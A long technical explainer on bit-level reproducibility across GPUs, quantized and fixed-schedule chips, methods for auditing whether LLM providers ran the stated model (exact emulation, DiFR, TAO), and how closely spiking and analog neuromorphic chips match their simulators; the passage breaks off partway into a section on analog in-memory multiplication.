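ReproFuse gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 for all seven matrix multiplications whose results had differed with NVIDIA's library. In full runs of three language models on four sets of questions, text generated with LayerCast differed between chips in five of the 12 combinations of model and question set, for at most 0.51% of questions. With ReproFuse, the text differed in one combination, on a single question. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse does not replace.

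ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, with the largest gains on the L40S. It converts weights inside the processor, so it reads half as much data from memory. But LayerCast is itself slow. Ordinary BF16 inference can use the tensor cores, which provide most of a modern GPU's arithmetic speed, while ReproFuse does not use them. The method should work on any chip that follows the standard, but nobody has yet shown this on other vendors' chips.

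Donaghy and colleagues made results repeat exactly across several vendors' chips, including during training, with Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that they also released in September 2026. Their software library produces the same bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the library makes every other chip do the same. It also keeps multiplication and addition as separate steps, whereas ReproFuse always merges them; either rule works as long as every chip follows it.

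Training adds further sources of variation. Open-1B fixes the order of the training text regardless of how many GPUs share the work, computes each random number from a seed and a position, and fixes the order in which the machines combine their weight updates. To check a training step, an auditor uses a single computer to work through each GPU's share in turn and add the results in that same order. The auditor then compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's state, with the published one. One computer would take far too long to check the whole run this way, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps.

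Reproducible training was 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one machine with eight H100s and 5.2 times slower on six machines. These figures exclude the time spent computing hashes, which the released run did at every step. With hashing, six machines processed 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times fewer than the 1,136,000 processed with ordinary PyTorch. The team used 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic because a reproducible BF16 version was 12.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on one machine. The integer version learned slightly less well.

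The objection about wasted speed is stronger here, because a company that only wants a good model would get a better one by using the same computing time for ordinary training. Open-1B uses the extra computing time to provide bit-for-bit evidence that the published weights came from the published data, which an ordinary training run can't provide.

### Why integers ignore order, and where they stop

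Integer addition doesn't round, so every order of addition gives the same answer as long as the total fits in the available bits. Quantization makes use of this property by replacing each weight and input with a small integer and a shared scale. In the common INT8 format, the integers run from −128 to 127, and the chip usually adds their products in a 32-bit total. If weights stay between −127 and 127, no product is larger than 16,256, so the sum of 131,072 products still fits in that total.

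Order doesn't matter even if the total overflows, provided that it wraps around like a car's odometer. The total is then wrong, but it is wrong in the same way every time. The trouble starts when hardware clips large values. Some older instructions on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, add products in pairs and cut off each pair's sum at 32,767. Take the products 18,000, 18,900, −10,000 and −10,000:

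- Pairing the two positive numbers gives 36,900, which the chip clips to 32,767. Adding −20,000 gives 12,767.
- Pairing each positive number with a negative one gives 8,000 and 8,900, which add up to the correct 16,900.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested integer networks on four Raspberry Pi computers with three designs of ARM processor. When they ran a small image classifier in FP32, switching to another set of kernels on the same computer changed the output bits for all 1,000 images but none of the predicted labels. The INT8 version gave identical bits on every computer with both sets of kernels.

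Two larger networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, also gave identical INT8 outputs on two of the processors for 500 images each. On a sample of 50 images, every intermediate value matched too. The processors appear to have used different instructions, since INT8 made ResNet50V2 about five times faster on the newer one but no faster on the older one. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra did not record which instructions the processors used. They also attribute differences between x86 chips to clipping. This is plausible, but they tested no x86 chip, and the earlier x86 study they set out to explain used FP32.

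After each integer sum, the chip must rescale the total to fit the next layer's 8-bit range, and this step involves rounding. If the total is 13 and the scale factor is 0.5, the exact result is 6.5. One driver could round it to 6 and another to 7. The ARM tests used software that happened to round the same way throughout, but integer addition doesn't guarantee this.

Without a common rule, the same network can give different results on different chips. Android's Neural Network API, for example, lets an app run a network on many makers' chips through the makers' own drivers. According to *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7*, a 2021 blog post, Android's tests accepted a driver if its quantized results were within one of the expected integer. For MobileNet, where errors build up over many layers, the tests allowed a difference of three. Android had relaxed the tests after objections from chip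 makers whose products didn't give repeatable results.

The post adds that a driver may adjust the scale itself, so a driver update could change a network's output even if the app stayed the same. It describes what Android allowed, but not how often results differed between phones. The Android case is compatible with the ARM study, which supports the claim that the order of addition doesn't affect integer sums. It shows that a whole network also needs an agreed rule for rescaling.

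Storing only the weights as integers isn't enough either, because the GPU still multiplies and adds in floating point. It did so with the quantized models whose outputs varied in Cankaya's tests.

Integer arithmetic usually saves time, unlike the other methods here, but it changes the network. The INT8 and FP32 versions of MobileNetV2 gave different labels for 8.0% of images, and those of ResNet50V2 did so for 6.8%. The disagreements were the same on both processors, so the hardware did not cause them.

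### Chips with a fixed schedule

The compiler for Groq's LPU plans every clock cycle in advance, so no partial result can arrive early and change the order of addition, and engineers know the running time beforehand.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared Groq's LPU with an H100 in 2024. For one input to their small graph network, the H100 took 2.17 milliseconds with ordinary operations and 3.92 with deterministic ones, while the LPU took 0.066. The index_add operation took 12 microseconds on the LPU, slightly less than the fastest version on the H100, which was nondeterministic. Some of the researchers worked for a Groq company. A tiny network with irregular additions is also a poor guide to large language models. They based their claim that the LPU is deterministic on its design and reported no repeated runs to test it.

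Since then, fixed-order kernels have given GPUs much of the same repeatability for language models, so the argument for a special chip now depends more on speed and predictable timing. Compiling ahead of time also doesn't solve the batch-size problem. AWS Neuron's *How to use vLLM Neuron features in your deployment* explains that Amazon's AI chips use a separate compiled program for each combination of text length and batch size. These programs can group the same additions differently, so a user's answer could still depend on how busy the server was.

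## Can someone else reconstruct what a digital chip computed?

Someone else can usually reconstruct what a digital chip computed if the operator kept the right records. A program on an ordinary processor can now recompute an NVIDIA GPU's results to the last bit, but it must be given the GPU model, the software and the batch size. Without those details, an auditor can still rerun the neural network on other hardware and test whether the recorded output differs from the rerun by no more than rounding alone could explain.

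### The auditor's problem

Suppose a company charges for a large language model, and a customer suspects that the company secretly runs a smaller one. An auditor has the prompt, the answer and a copy of the large model, but no access to the company's servers. If the auditor reruns the prompt on another GPU and gets a different answer, the company may have cheated, or the two machines may have added the same numbers in a different order.

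Auditors worry about mistakes as much as fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites a comparison of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called outside tools.

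The auditor can either imitate the original chip exactly or accept any result within a tolerance.

### Working out a tensor core from the outside

Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, a system that imitates NVIDIA's tensor cores on an ordinary processor. They fed the cores carefully chosen numbers and worked out the circuit's behaviour from the results. Each test summed 16 products and a running total.

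- Order of addition: the test sets some of the numbers to large values that cancel, such as 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, and the rest to 2⁻²⁰. Small numbers disappear if they share a group with large ones. If the large values make up a whole group, they cancel before the small numbers arrive, and nothing is lost. On Ampere chips such as the A100, this happened only for the running total together with the first eight products. The core must therefore add those nine numbers first and the other eight products afterwards.
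- Internal precision: the core adds 1, −1 and a small power of two. On Ampere, 2⁻²⁴ survived and anything smaller vanished.
- Rounding: with 1 and −1 still in the sum, a third product equal to three-quarters of 2⁻²⁴ gave 0. Rounding to the nearest value would have given 2⁻²⁴, so the core simply cuts off the extra digits. It does the same when it converts the final sum to FP32. Adding 3 to 37,748,736 returned 37,748,736, although FP32 can hold 37,748,740, which is closer to the true sum.
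- Normalisation: the core added 2.25 (computed as 1.5 × 1.5), −2.25 and 2⁻²⁴, and the small number survived. Like the V100, the core therefore normalises only after adding, which means that it doesn't first rewrite 2.25 as 1.125 × 2.
- Very small numbers: FP16 stores values close to zero, called subnormal numbers, with fewer significant digits. If the core multiplies one of these by a large number, the product has an ordinary size, but the core doesn't normalise it before the addition. Other small terms in the sum are then easier to lose.

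The finished program matched the results from real GPUs on all 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications in the main test. Badash and colleagues report that it also reproduced 4096 × 4096 products perfectly. Each took 41 to 53 seconds on the processor of an Apple M4 Pro.

Knowing which GPU did the work is enough to reconstruct a single tensor-core instruction, but not the computation of a commercial service, where the kernel determines how partial sums are combined. The paper says an auditor needs to know only the GPU, but its main test compared the program with kernels the researchers had written themselves, and it left attention and complete models for later work.

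### From one instruction to a whole model

Cankaya's emulator, described earlier, covers a complete language model. Cankaya built it on published descriptions of the tensor cores, but it also had to reproduce everything the GPU does between matrix multiplications.

The GPU's approximations of exponentials, reciprocals and square roots were one obstacle. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the GPU's exponential instruction and saved the results in a 4 GB table. The emulator looks up exponentials in that table, so the auditor doesn't need a GPU.

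Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how NVIDIA's cuBLAS library chooses kernels, but used the library's functions that report which kernel it would choose to build a catalogue. The catalogue covers hundreds of thousands of matrix shapes in a few megabytes. The emulator then matches each kernel to one of four ways of ordering the additions.

The catalogue matters most for short texts. With 256 tokens on an L40, cuBLAS and NVIDIA's open-source kernels differed on 71% of the outputs of one matrix multiplication, mostly by one or two units in the last place. A check that emulated the wrong kernel would therefore have rejected an honest operator's results.

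The emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared for an attention block with 4,000 tokens on an A100. It also matched the feed-forward block, the other main type of block, on four GPU models. The only remaining mismatch was on the H100 with 100 tokens, where 37.9% of the values in one multiplication differed. In that case, cuBLAS had picked a proprietary kernel whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out.

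Later work should make such gaps easier to close. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, worked out from the outside how cuBLAS orders its sums. They wrote kernels that match it bit for bit on the H100 and the newer GB200 and GB300, except where cuBLAS had a bug. For each kernel they list only the settings that affect the order of addition, such as where it splits a long sum. Their kernels run on a GPU, so an auditor without one would have to combine these lists with an emulated tensor core.

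### What the operator has to record

Besides the text and the sampler's settings, Cankaya lists five things that an auditor needs for an exact reconstruction:

1. the GPU model
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the operator used
3. how the operator divided the work among GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer
4. the software versions and any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every step

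Recording the batch size takes only one whole number per step. A server that mixes prompt reading and answer writing in one batch must also record which of the two stages each request was in and how long its text was.

The operator only needs to store a hash of one value from late in the computation, such as the last layer's hidden state at the last token, rather than billions of intermediate values. Almost any earlier difference would change that value, so the auditor can check the computation by recomputing the value and comparing hashes.

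Batch-invariant kernels remove the need to record the batch size, but an auditor then cannot use the output to tell how many requests the server was handling.

Cankaya emulated only NVIDIA chips, although other researchers have measured AMD's matrix units in a similar way. The emulator also handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few parts of the network. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but did not emulate the model. The emulator does not cover training either. The five records are not enough if a kernel uses atomic additions.

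### How many records to check

Emulation is slow, so an auditor would check a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true one. The chance that k checks find at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of records are false and the auditor checks 3,200, the probability P of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%. The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. If false records are ten times rarer, the auditor needs ten times as many checks to reach the same probability.

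The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check works only half the time, p is in effect halved, and the 96% falls to 80%. Sampling also rarely finds isolated false records. If one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Someone investigating an accident therefore has to reconstruct the specific run involved.

Cankaya estimates that, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, checking 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each would keep about three server processors busy for a day, or at least 30 with the extra work of emulation. This looks optimistic, because Hawkeye's published times amount to about 2.7 billion operations a second, and at that speed one M4 Pro would need more than 40 years for the same sample. Badash and colleagues had not optimised their program, so a much faster one is plausible, but nobody has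 yet shown an emulator that meets Cankaya's estimate. An auditor who owns the same type of GPU can rerun the computation on it instead of emulating it. Cooper and colleagues point out that kernels that give the same bits on every chip would also make slow replay unnecessary.

### Comparing tokens statistically

Operators often can't or won't provide such detailed records. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR (divergence from reference) for this situation. The auditor needs the model's weights and the sampler's seed, but can use a different GPU and different software from the operator's.

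Many programs that serve language models pick a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same random numbers, so any disagreement about the winner must come from the scores. Suppose the auditor's totals are 12.30 for "Queens" and 12.25 for "New", but the company's answer has "New". That token gets a penalty of 0.05, the gap between the two totals. Rounding could easily explain a gap that small, but a penalty of 3 would be much more suspicious. If both sides chose the same token, the penalty is zero.

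The auditor feeds the whole recorded answer through the model at once instead of generating a new one. One changed token therefore can't disrupt the comparison of later tokens, and the check runs several times faster than generating the answer did.

A single token proves little, because 97–99% of tokens usually matched in honest runs and 92–93% still matched when the company's version stored its weights in four bits. The auditor therefore averages the penalties over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

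The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with honest runs on both A100 and H200 GPUs. A score of 1 means the test separated altered runs from honest ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The scores count only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Change to the model or sampler | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
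|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attention's stored values in 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

DiFR did not detect the temperature change because the change altered fewer tokens than an honest switch of GPU did. About 99% of tokens still matched at the wrong temperature, compared with 97% for an honest run on an A100. But when both sides used the same GPU type and software, DiFR could detect the change from a few thousand tokens.

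The false-alarm rate also depends on which setups the auditor accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct Qwen model with Hugging Face's software, its output differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit version's did. They reasonably left this setup out of the honest group, but a company using the same software in good faith could have failed the test.

A second version of DiFR compares compressed hidden states instead of tokens. It is far more sensitive, and detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, but the company has to compute and send a little extra data. The comparison can show that the right model processed the text, but not that the sampler chose those words.

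In November 2025 the team tried the token version on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They used temperature 0, which removes the need for a shared seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. The test was good at showing that a service differed from the reference, but finding out why took manual inspection.

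### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

DiFR checks a batch of answers and can't identify the step that went wrong. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets an error band for every operation in a network, such as one matrix multiplication. The models it tests have 1,000 to 5,000 operations.

They calculate one band from the rules of rounding. In FP32, rounding changes a result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴. If a chip adds n numbers one after another, the error in the total is at most

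(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.024. Rounding errors seldom all point the same way, so Yao and colleagues prefer a tighter limit that grows with the square root of n. In this example it is about 0.0015. It holds with a probability of at least 99.93%, provided that the rounding errors are independent and average to zero.

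They obtained a second band by running 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recording how far the results of each operation differed, and multiplying the largest differences by three. In language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated limits.

A dispute then proceeds as follows:

1. The company publishes hashes of the model, the input and the output.
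2. A challenger reruns the model and objects if the result falls outside the measured band.
3. The company cuts the list of operations into slices and commits to the values that pass between them.
4. The challenger finds the first slice whose output is outside the band, and the company cuts that slice up again.
5. When a single operation is left, a check against the calculated band settles the matter if the error is large. Otherwise a small committee reruns the operation and votes, using the measured band.

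Both sides have already accepted the inputs to the disputed slice, so rounding errors from earlier operations can't build up and affect the result. For BERT-large, an older language model, a dispute took about 11 rounds with two slices per round and about three rounds with 12 slices per round. Across the four models tested, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computing as one run of the model.

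None of 1,000 honest inputs caused a dispute, though a test of this size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. Yao and colleagues also tried to change a model's prediction by altering intermediate values while staying inside the bands. With the measured band, all 1,250 attempts on each of three models failed. With only the tighter calculated band, up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded, depending on how unlikely the target token was. With the plain worst-case limit, up to 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large succeeded, so that limit was far too loose for this model.

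The measured band is the better test, but a new GPU or software version may require new measurements. The calculated bands assume that the chip rounds to the nearest value, and the tests used FP32. Tensor cores cut digits off instead of rounding, so the bands would need to be recalculated for the way most language models run.

Near-ties between tokens are a problem for any tolerance, because either choice may be acceptable. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-break rule beforehand. This would settle most cases, but two machines that both run the model faithfully could still compute slightly different gaps, one just small enough to count as a tie and the other not.

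### What each kind of check establishes

| | Exact emulation | DiFR's token comparison | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed besides the weights | The five records | The seed, or answers at temperature 0 | Error bands and the company's cooperation in a dispute |
| Meaning of a pass | The stated setup produces exactly these bits | A batch of answers fits the stated model | The result is within the accepted error |
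| What it can miss | Changes that leave the recorded bits the same | Small changes and single wrong answers | Changes that stay inside the bands |
| False alarms | None, if the records and the emulator are right | At most 1% of batches, by choice of threshold | None in 1,000 honest inputs |

Exact emulation gives the strongest evidence about a single answer, but a mismatch is harder to interpret. The company may have run another model, or someone may have recorded the wrong software version. Tolerance checks allow small differences, so they can pass despite such recording errors, but also despite small deliberate changes.

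Cryptographic proofs would let an auditor check a computation without repeating all of it, but they are still very slow for large models. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single inference with Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours. Nearly all of that time went into running the model in integer arithmetic. Preparing the proof, which covered a sample of five of the computation's 163 pieces, took 21 minutes.

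### Rounding as a signature of the hardware

Because rounding differences are repeatable, they can reveal which system produced a result. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) proposed identifying hardware from small deviations in a network's outputs. It also introduced boundary samples, inputs so close to the border between two classes that different machines give them different labels. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) built on this idea. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reported that text replies alone can be enough to identify the system running a known model.

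The signature identifies a class of machines, not a single chip. Cankaya compared the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B on seven NVIDIA products. The A100s matched one another, and two versions of the H100 matched each other and the newer H200 exactly. The A100, A40, H100 and L40S all differed from one another. Cankaya attributes every difference to a change of architecture, but NVIDIA sells both the A100 and the A40 as Ampere chips, so the architecture's name doesn't fully predict the signature.

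Software also changes a chip's fingerprint. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), an A40, an RTX A6000 and an RTX 3090 Ti shared one fingerprint under an older version of PyTorch and a different one under a newer version.

An auditor who reruns a computation on another type of GPU can check only some details of how it was originally run. Cankaya compared results from an A100 with reruns on an H100. A wrong number format caused a difference more than 20 times as large as the change of GPU did, and a different attention method caused one 5 to 10 times as large. The effects of a wrong batch size or a wrong division of work among GPUs were indistinguishable from the effect of changing the GPU. Checking these last two details requires the original type of GPU or an exact emulator of it.

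A matching signature is also weaker evidence of which hardware was used than of what was computed. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses rounding differences to help identify a GPU's class but describes the link as "not a secure binding". An emulator on an ordinary processor can produce the same bits as an A100, so the bits alone can't prove that an A100 ran the computation.

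## Do spiking chips behave as their simulators predict?

Digital spiking chips can behave exactly as a simulator predicts if the simulator copies the chip's rounding and the order of its calculations. One emulator matched every spike that a 500-neuron network produced on Intel's Loihi over 100,000 time steps. General-purpose neuroscience simulators use different arithmetic and usually match the chip only approximately. Chips with analog neurons have electrical noise, so a simulator can at best predict how likely each result is.

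### A spiking neuron in numbers

Many spiking chips update each neuron's decaying total with a version of the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Brian2Loihi*, set out the version in the first Loihi chip. Each neuron stores two whole numbers, an input current I and a voltage v, and updates them once per time step:

I(t) = I(t − 1) − round(a × I(t − 1)) + w × s(t)

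v(t) = v(t − 1) − round(b × v(t − 1)) + I(t)

Here s(t) is 1 if a spike arrives in that step and 0 otherwise, w is the weight of the connection, and a and b are the fractions that leak away. The chip rounds each loss away from zero. If the new voltage is above a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its voltage returns to zero.

Suppose the current loses half its value in each step and the voltage loses a quarter. The weight is 64, the threshold is 128, and spikes arrive in steps 1 and 4.

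| Step | Spike arrives | Current | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | No | 64 − 32 = 32 | 64 − 16 + 32 = 80 |
| 3 | No | 32 − 16 = 16 | 80 − 20 + 16 = 76 |
| 4 | Yes | 16 − 8 + 64 = 72 | 76 − 19 + 72 = 129 |

The voltage passes the threshold in step 4, so the neuron fires. If the second spike arrives one step later, the voltage is 65 in step 4. In step 5 it loses 17 (a quarter of 65, rounded up) and gains 68, reaching 116, so the neuron does not fire.

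Timing therefore matters as much as value. A one-step delay removes the output spike, as would a one-unit error in the voltage at step 4. Every neuron further along then receives different input, much as one changed token alters the rest of a language model's answer.

### Spikes that arrive in the wrong step

Many spiking chips have no common clock to keep their cores in lockstep, so messages can arrive in an unpredictable order. If the chip only adds integers, the order within a time step doesn't affect the result, because integers have the same sum in any order. But the result can change if a core counts a spike in the wrong time step.

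*Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes how IBM's TrueNorth design avoids this. Every core receives a tick 1,000 times a second. Between ticks, the cores exchange spikes without a clock, but each arriving spike waits in a buffer until its scheduled step.

SpiNNaker2, a chip with 152 small processors that simulate neurons in software, gives a weaker guarantee. A timer starts each step, typically every millisecond, and each processor then works through the spikes that arrived during the previous step. If a processor is still busy when the timer goes off, it starts the next step late. By then its queue may also hold spikes from the new step, which it handles as if they had arrived during the previous one. In the example above, a spike meant for step 5 could count in step 4, and the neuron would fire when it should not.

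For this reason, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, warn that exact reproducibility is not guaranteed under heavy load. The software logs each delay and reports it after the run. Users can then see which runs to distrust, but to reconstruct one, they would also need to know which spikes landed in the wrong step.

Users can avoid the problem by allowing more time per step. Scholze and colleagues ran a gesture-recognition network of 7,859 neurons at two clock speeds. At the lower speed, many processors needed almost 2 milliseconds per step, so the team set the steps to 3 milliseconds. At the higher speed, 1 millisecond was enough. Accuracy was 92.04% at both speeds and when the processors switched between them automatically. This suggests that speed made no difference, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the spikes matched, since two runs can misclassify different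 gestures and still get the same score.

### Emulators that match the chip exactly

IBM built the Compass simulator for one-to-one equivalence with the TrueNorth chip. Preissl and colleagues designed both the chip and the software to make this possible. They used digital neurons instead of analog ones, and they drew the random numbers that some neurons need from pseudorandom generators whose seeds the user can set. A mismatch between chip and simulator would therefore indicate a bug. The engineers used Compass for regression testing, rerunning the same tests after each design change to check that nothing had broken.

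TrueNorth was still in development at the time, so the equivalence was a design rule that had not yet been tested on a finished chip. Exact prediction was also slow at large scale. On a supercomputer with 262,144 processors, Compass simulated 65 billion neurons 388 times slower than real time.

Michaelis and colleagues compared their emulator with a physical Loihi chip. They built the emulator on Brian, a widely used neuroscience simulator, but had to replace Brian's rounding and change the order in which it updates variables. For a single neuron, the emulated current and voltage matched the chip's perfectly, except for a short period after each spike when Loihi uses the memory that normally stores the voltage to count time steps.

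The harder test used a network of 400 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and 100 inhibitory ones, which make them less likely to. The neurons fed back into one another and received irregular background spikes. Such networks are chaotic, so one wrong spike would soon have changed the whole pattern. Every spike, voltage and current still matched for all 100,000 steps. This is much stronger evidence than a match on a simple network, where small errors might have no visible effect.

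The emulator no longer matched the chip when the chip learned, that is, adjusted its own weights as it ran. Loihi's learning rules use a fading record of recent spikes and round it randomly, so 5.3 becomes 5 with a probability of 70% and 6 with a probability of 30%. Michaelis and colleagues didn't know how the chip generates its random numbers, so they could imitate only the probabilities. The emulator's weight differed from the chip's by 2.7% of the maximum weight on average, and the gap didn't grow over time.

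Loihi rounds the same way every time it runs the same network configuration, so its learning is deterministic. Outsiders can predict only the distribution of its results, but someone who knew the random number generator and its seed could probably remove the remaining prediction error.

### The chip and the neuron equations

An emulator such as Brian2Loihi predicts what a particular chip will do, whereas general-purpose simulators such as NEST and NEURON solve the equations that describe a neuron. Even a repeatable chip may give results that differ from those of a general-purpose simulator. *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* (2022) compared Loihi with NEST for 20 sets of neuron parameters. The voltages agreed closely but not exactly, because NEST uses an exact solution of the equations while Loihi makes a small error in every time step.

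The newer Loihi 2 can produce repeatable results that still differ from a simulator's. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, ran a model of a worm's 302 neurons on the chip with 25 random seeds and compared each run with the NEURON simulator. The similarity scores had a standard deviation of zero. The input was constant and the neuron rule had no random part, so changing the seed probably had no effect and the test amounts to repeating the same run 25 times.

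Agreement with NEURON was much weaker. Only two neurons fired, and their spike counts differed from NEURON's by one on average, out of about 19 spikes. When Rosen and colleagues simulated these two neurons alone, the correlation between the chip's voltages and NEURON's was −0.14, because the peaks came at slightly different times. The correlation across the larger models was 0.43. The team had tuned the chip's settings to bring the results closer together, so the agreement partly reflects that tuning rather than prediction. They attribute the mismatch to the simpler neuron and connection rules they used on the chip, not to a limit of the hardware.

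Larger brain models often include random input, so single spikes can be compared only if the chip and the simulator draw the same random numbers. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, put a model of a fruit fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons on 12 chips. They validated it by comparing each neuron's average firing rate over several runs. For a standard model of the cortex, *Constructive community race* (2025) recommends averaging over at least ten random seeds. Averages are a sensible measure when the model is random, but they can hide mistakes.

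### Reproducing a brain model on SpiNNaker

In *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018) found several such mistakes when they moved a well-known model to SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker2. Eugene Izhikevich published the model in 2006 to demonstrate polychronisation, in which groups of neurons fire in a precise sequence instead of all at once. The model has 1,000 neurons, and spikes take 1 to 20 milliseconds to travel between them.

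The team ran Izhikevich's C program for five simulated hours and saved the weights after each hour. They then switched learning off, loaded each saved state into both the C program and SpiNNaker, and gave both the same input for 60 simulated seconds. They compared how often neurons fired, how regular each neuron's spikes were, and how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated. They didn't require individual spikes to match, because they regarded details such as the number format as separate from the mathematical model.

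It took three rounds to reach acceptable agreement:

1. With the equation solver supplied in SpiNNaker's software, firing rates and correlations were clearly wrong.
2. The team found numerical errors on both sides and rewrote the neuron calculation for both. Rates and correlations then agreed, but SpiNNaker's spikes were too regular.
3. A comparison of single neurons exposed a bug in SpiNNaker's new threshold check. After the team fixed it, all three statistics agreed closely, although SpiNNaker's neurons still fired slightly more often.

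One of the errors in the second round was that the original C program checked the threshold only once per millisecond. By then, a voltage that should have reset at 30 millivolts could have reached 1,700, and this overshoot delayed later spikes. The new version calculated the voltage in 16 smaller steps per millisecond and checked the threshold after each.

Another error came from SpiNNaker's number format, which keeps 15 binary places after the point. The neuron equation contains the constant 0.04, which the compiler stored as 1310/32768, or 0.03997802. For a neuron at −75 millivolts with no input and its recovery variable at zero, the equation is

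0.04 × 75² + 5 × (−75) + 140 = −10.

SpiNNaker's constant gives −10.12 instead. The voltage falls slightly too fast, so the next spike comes late. Storing the constant with eight more binary places reduced the error to about 0.0002.

All these causes are the same in every run, so they make the simulator's predictions wrong without making the chip less repeatable. Averages are a weak check for them, since two of the three statistics looked right after the second round while the bug was still there.

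Trensch and colleagues call their method "substantiation" because validation would mean comparing the model with recordings from a real brain, and they had no suitable ones. Agreement between two programs is only circumstantial evidence that either is right. For instance, both versions still delivered spikes at whole milliseconds, so comparing them couldn't reveal any error this causes. The original program wasn't a fixed standard either, since it produced about 34% fewer polychronous groups after the corrections in the second round.

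### Neurons made of analog circuits

BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, implements each of its 512 neurons as an analog circuit. The neuron's voltage is a real voltage in that circuit, not a calculated number, and it changes about 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than in a biological neuron. Digital circuits store the weights and carry the spikes. The voltage changes continuously, without time steps or rounding, but neuron circuits made to the same design behave slightly differently.

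Calibration reduces these differences. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works for synapse drivers, the circuits that pass incoming spikes to a row of connections. Small manufacturing differences make some drivers too strong and others too weak, so each driver has a correction with 16 settings. A program repeatedly measures the driver's strength and raises or lowers the setting, halving the remaining range each time. With only 16 settings, a small offset usually remains.

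Before they had a chip, the designers tried this procedure in simulation, calibrating 128 drivers with random manufacturing variations. When they later calibrated 128 drivers on the finished chip, the distribution of offsets was very similar to the simulated one, both before and after calibration. The simulation predicted how much the drivers would vary as a group, but the designers still had to measure each driver to find its offset.

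Grübl and colleagues could compare simulated and physical digital logic more directly, by running the same test programs on a simulation of the design and on the chip. That simulation used simplified models of the analog blocks, so the analog circuits needed separate simulations.

Calibration corrects fixed differences between circuits, but it can't remove electrical noise that changes from one run to the next. Suppose an analog version of the neuron in the table reaches 129 on average, just above its threshold of 128. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% of the threshold, the neuron fires in about 78% of runs. Perfect calibration would put the average at exactly 129 but leave the 78% unchanged. The offsets that Grübl and colleagues plotted describe differences between drivers, so they don't show how large this noise is on BrainScaleS-2. Measuring it would require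 running one program many times on the same calibrated chip.

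## How closely can the output of an analog chip be predicted?

Engineers can predict the average result an analog chip will return and how widely results will scatter around it, but not the exact result. On recent chips, the typical error of one matrix multiplication is between 3% and 7% of the largest output. Some of this error stays the same until the chip rewrites its weights, some grows slowly as the stored values drift, and some changes with every reading. A network can keep nearly the same accuracy despite these errors, but its individual outputs differ between chips and between runs.

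### Multiplying with currents

An analog in-memory chip holds a layer's weights in a grid of memory cells, often 512 rows by 512 columns. It multiplies in four steps:

1. Before use, the chip writes each weight into a cell as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows. The largest weight gets the highest conductance that a cell can reliably hold, for example 25 microsiemens (µS), and the others scale with it.
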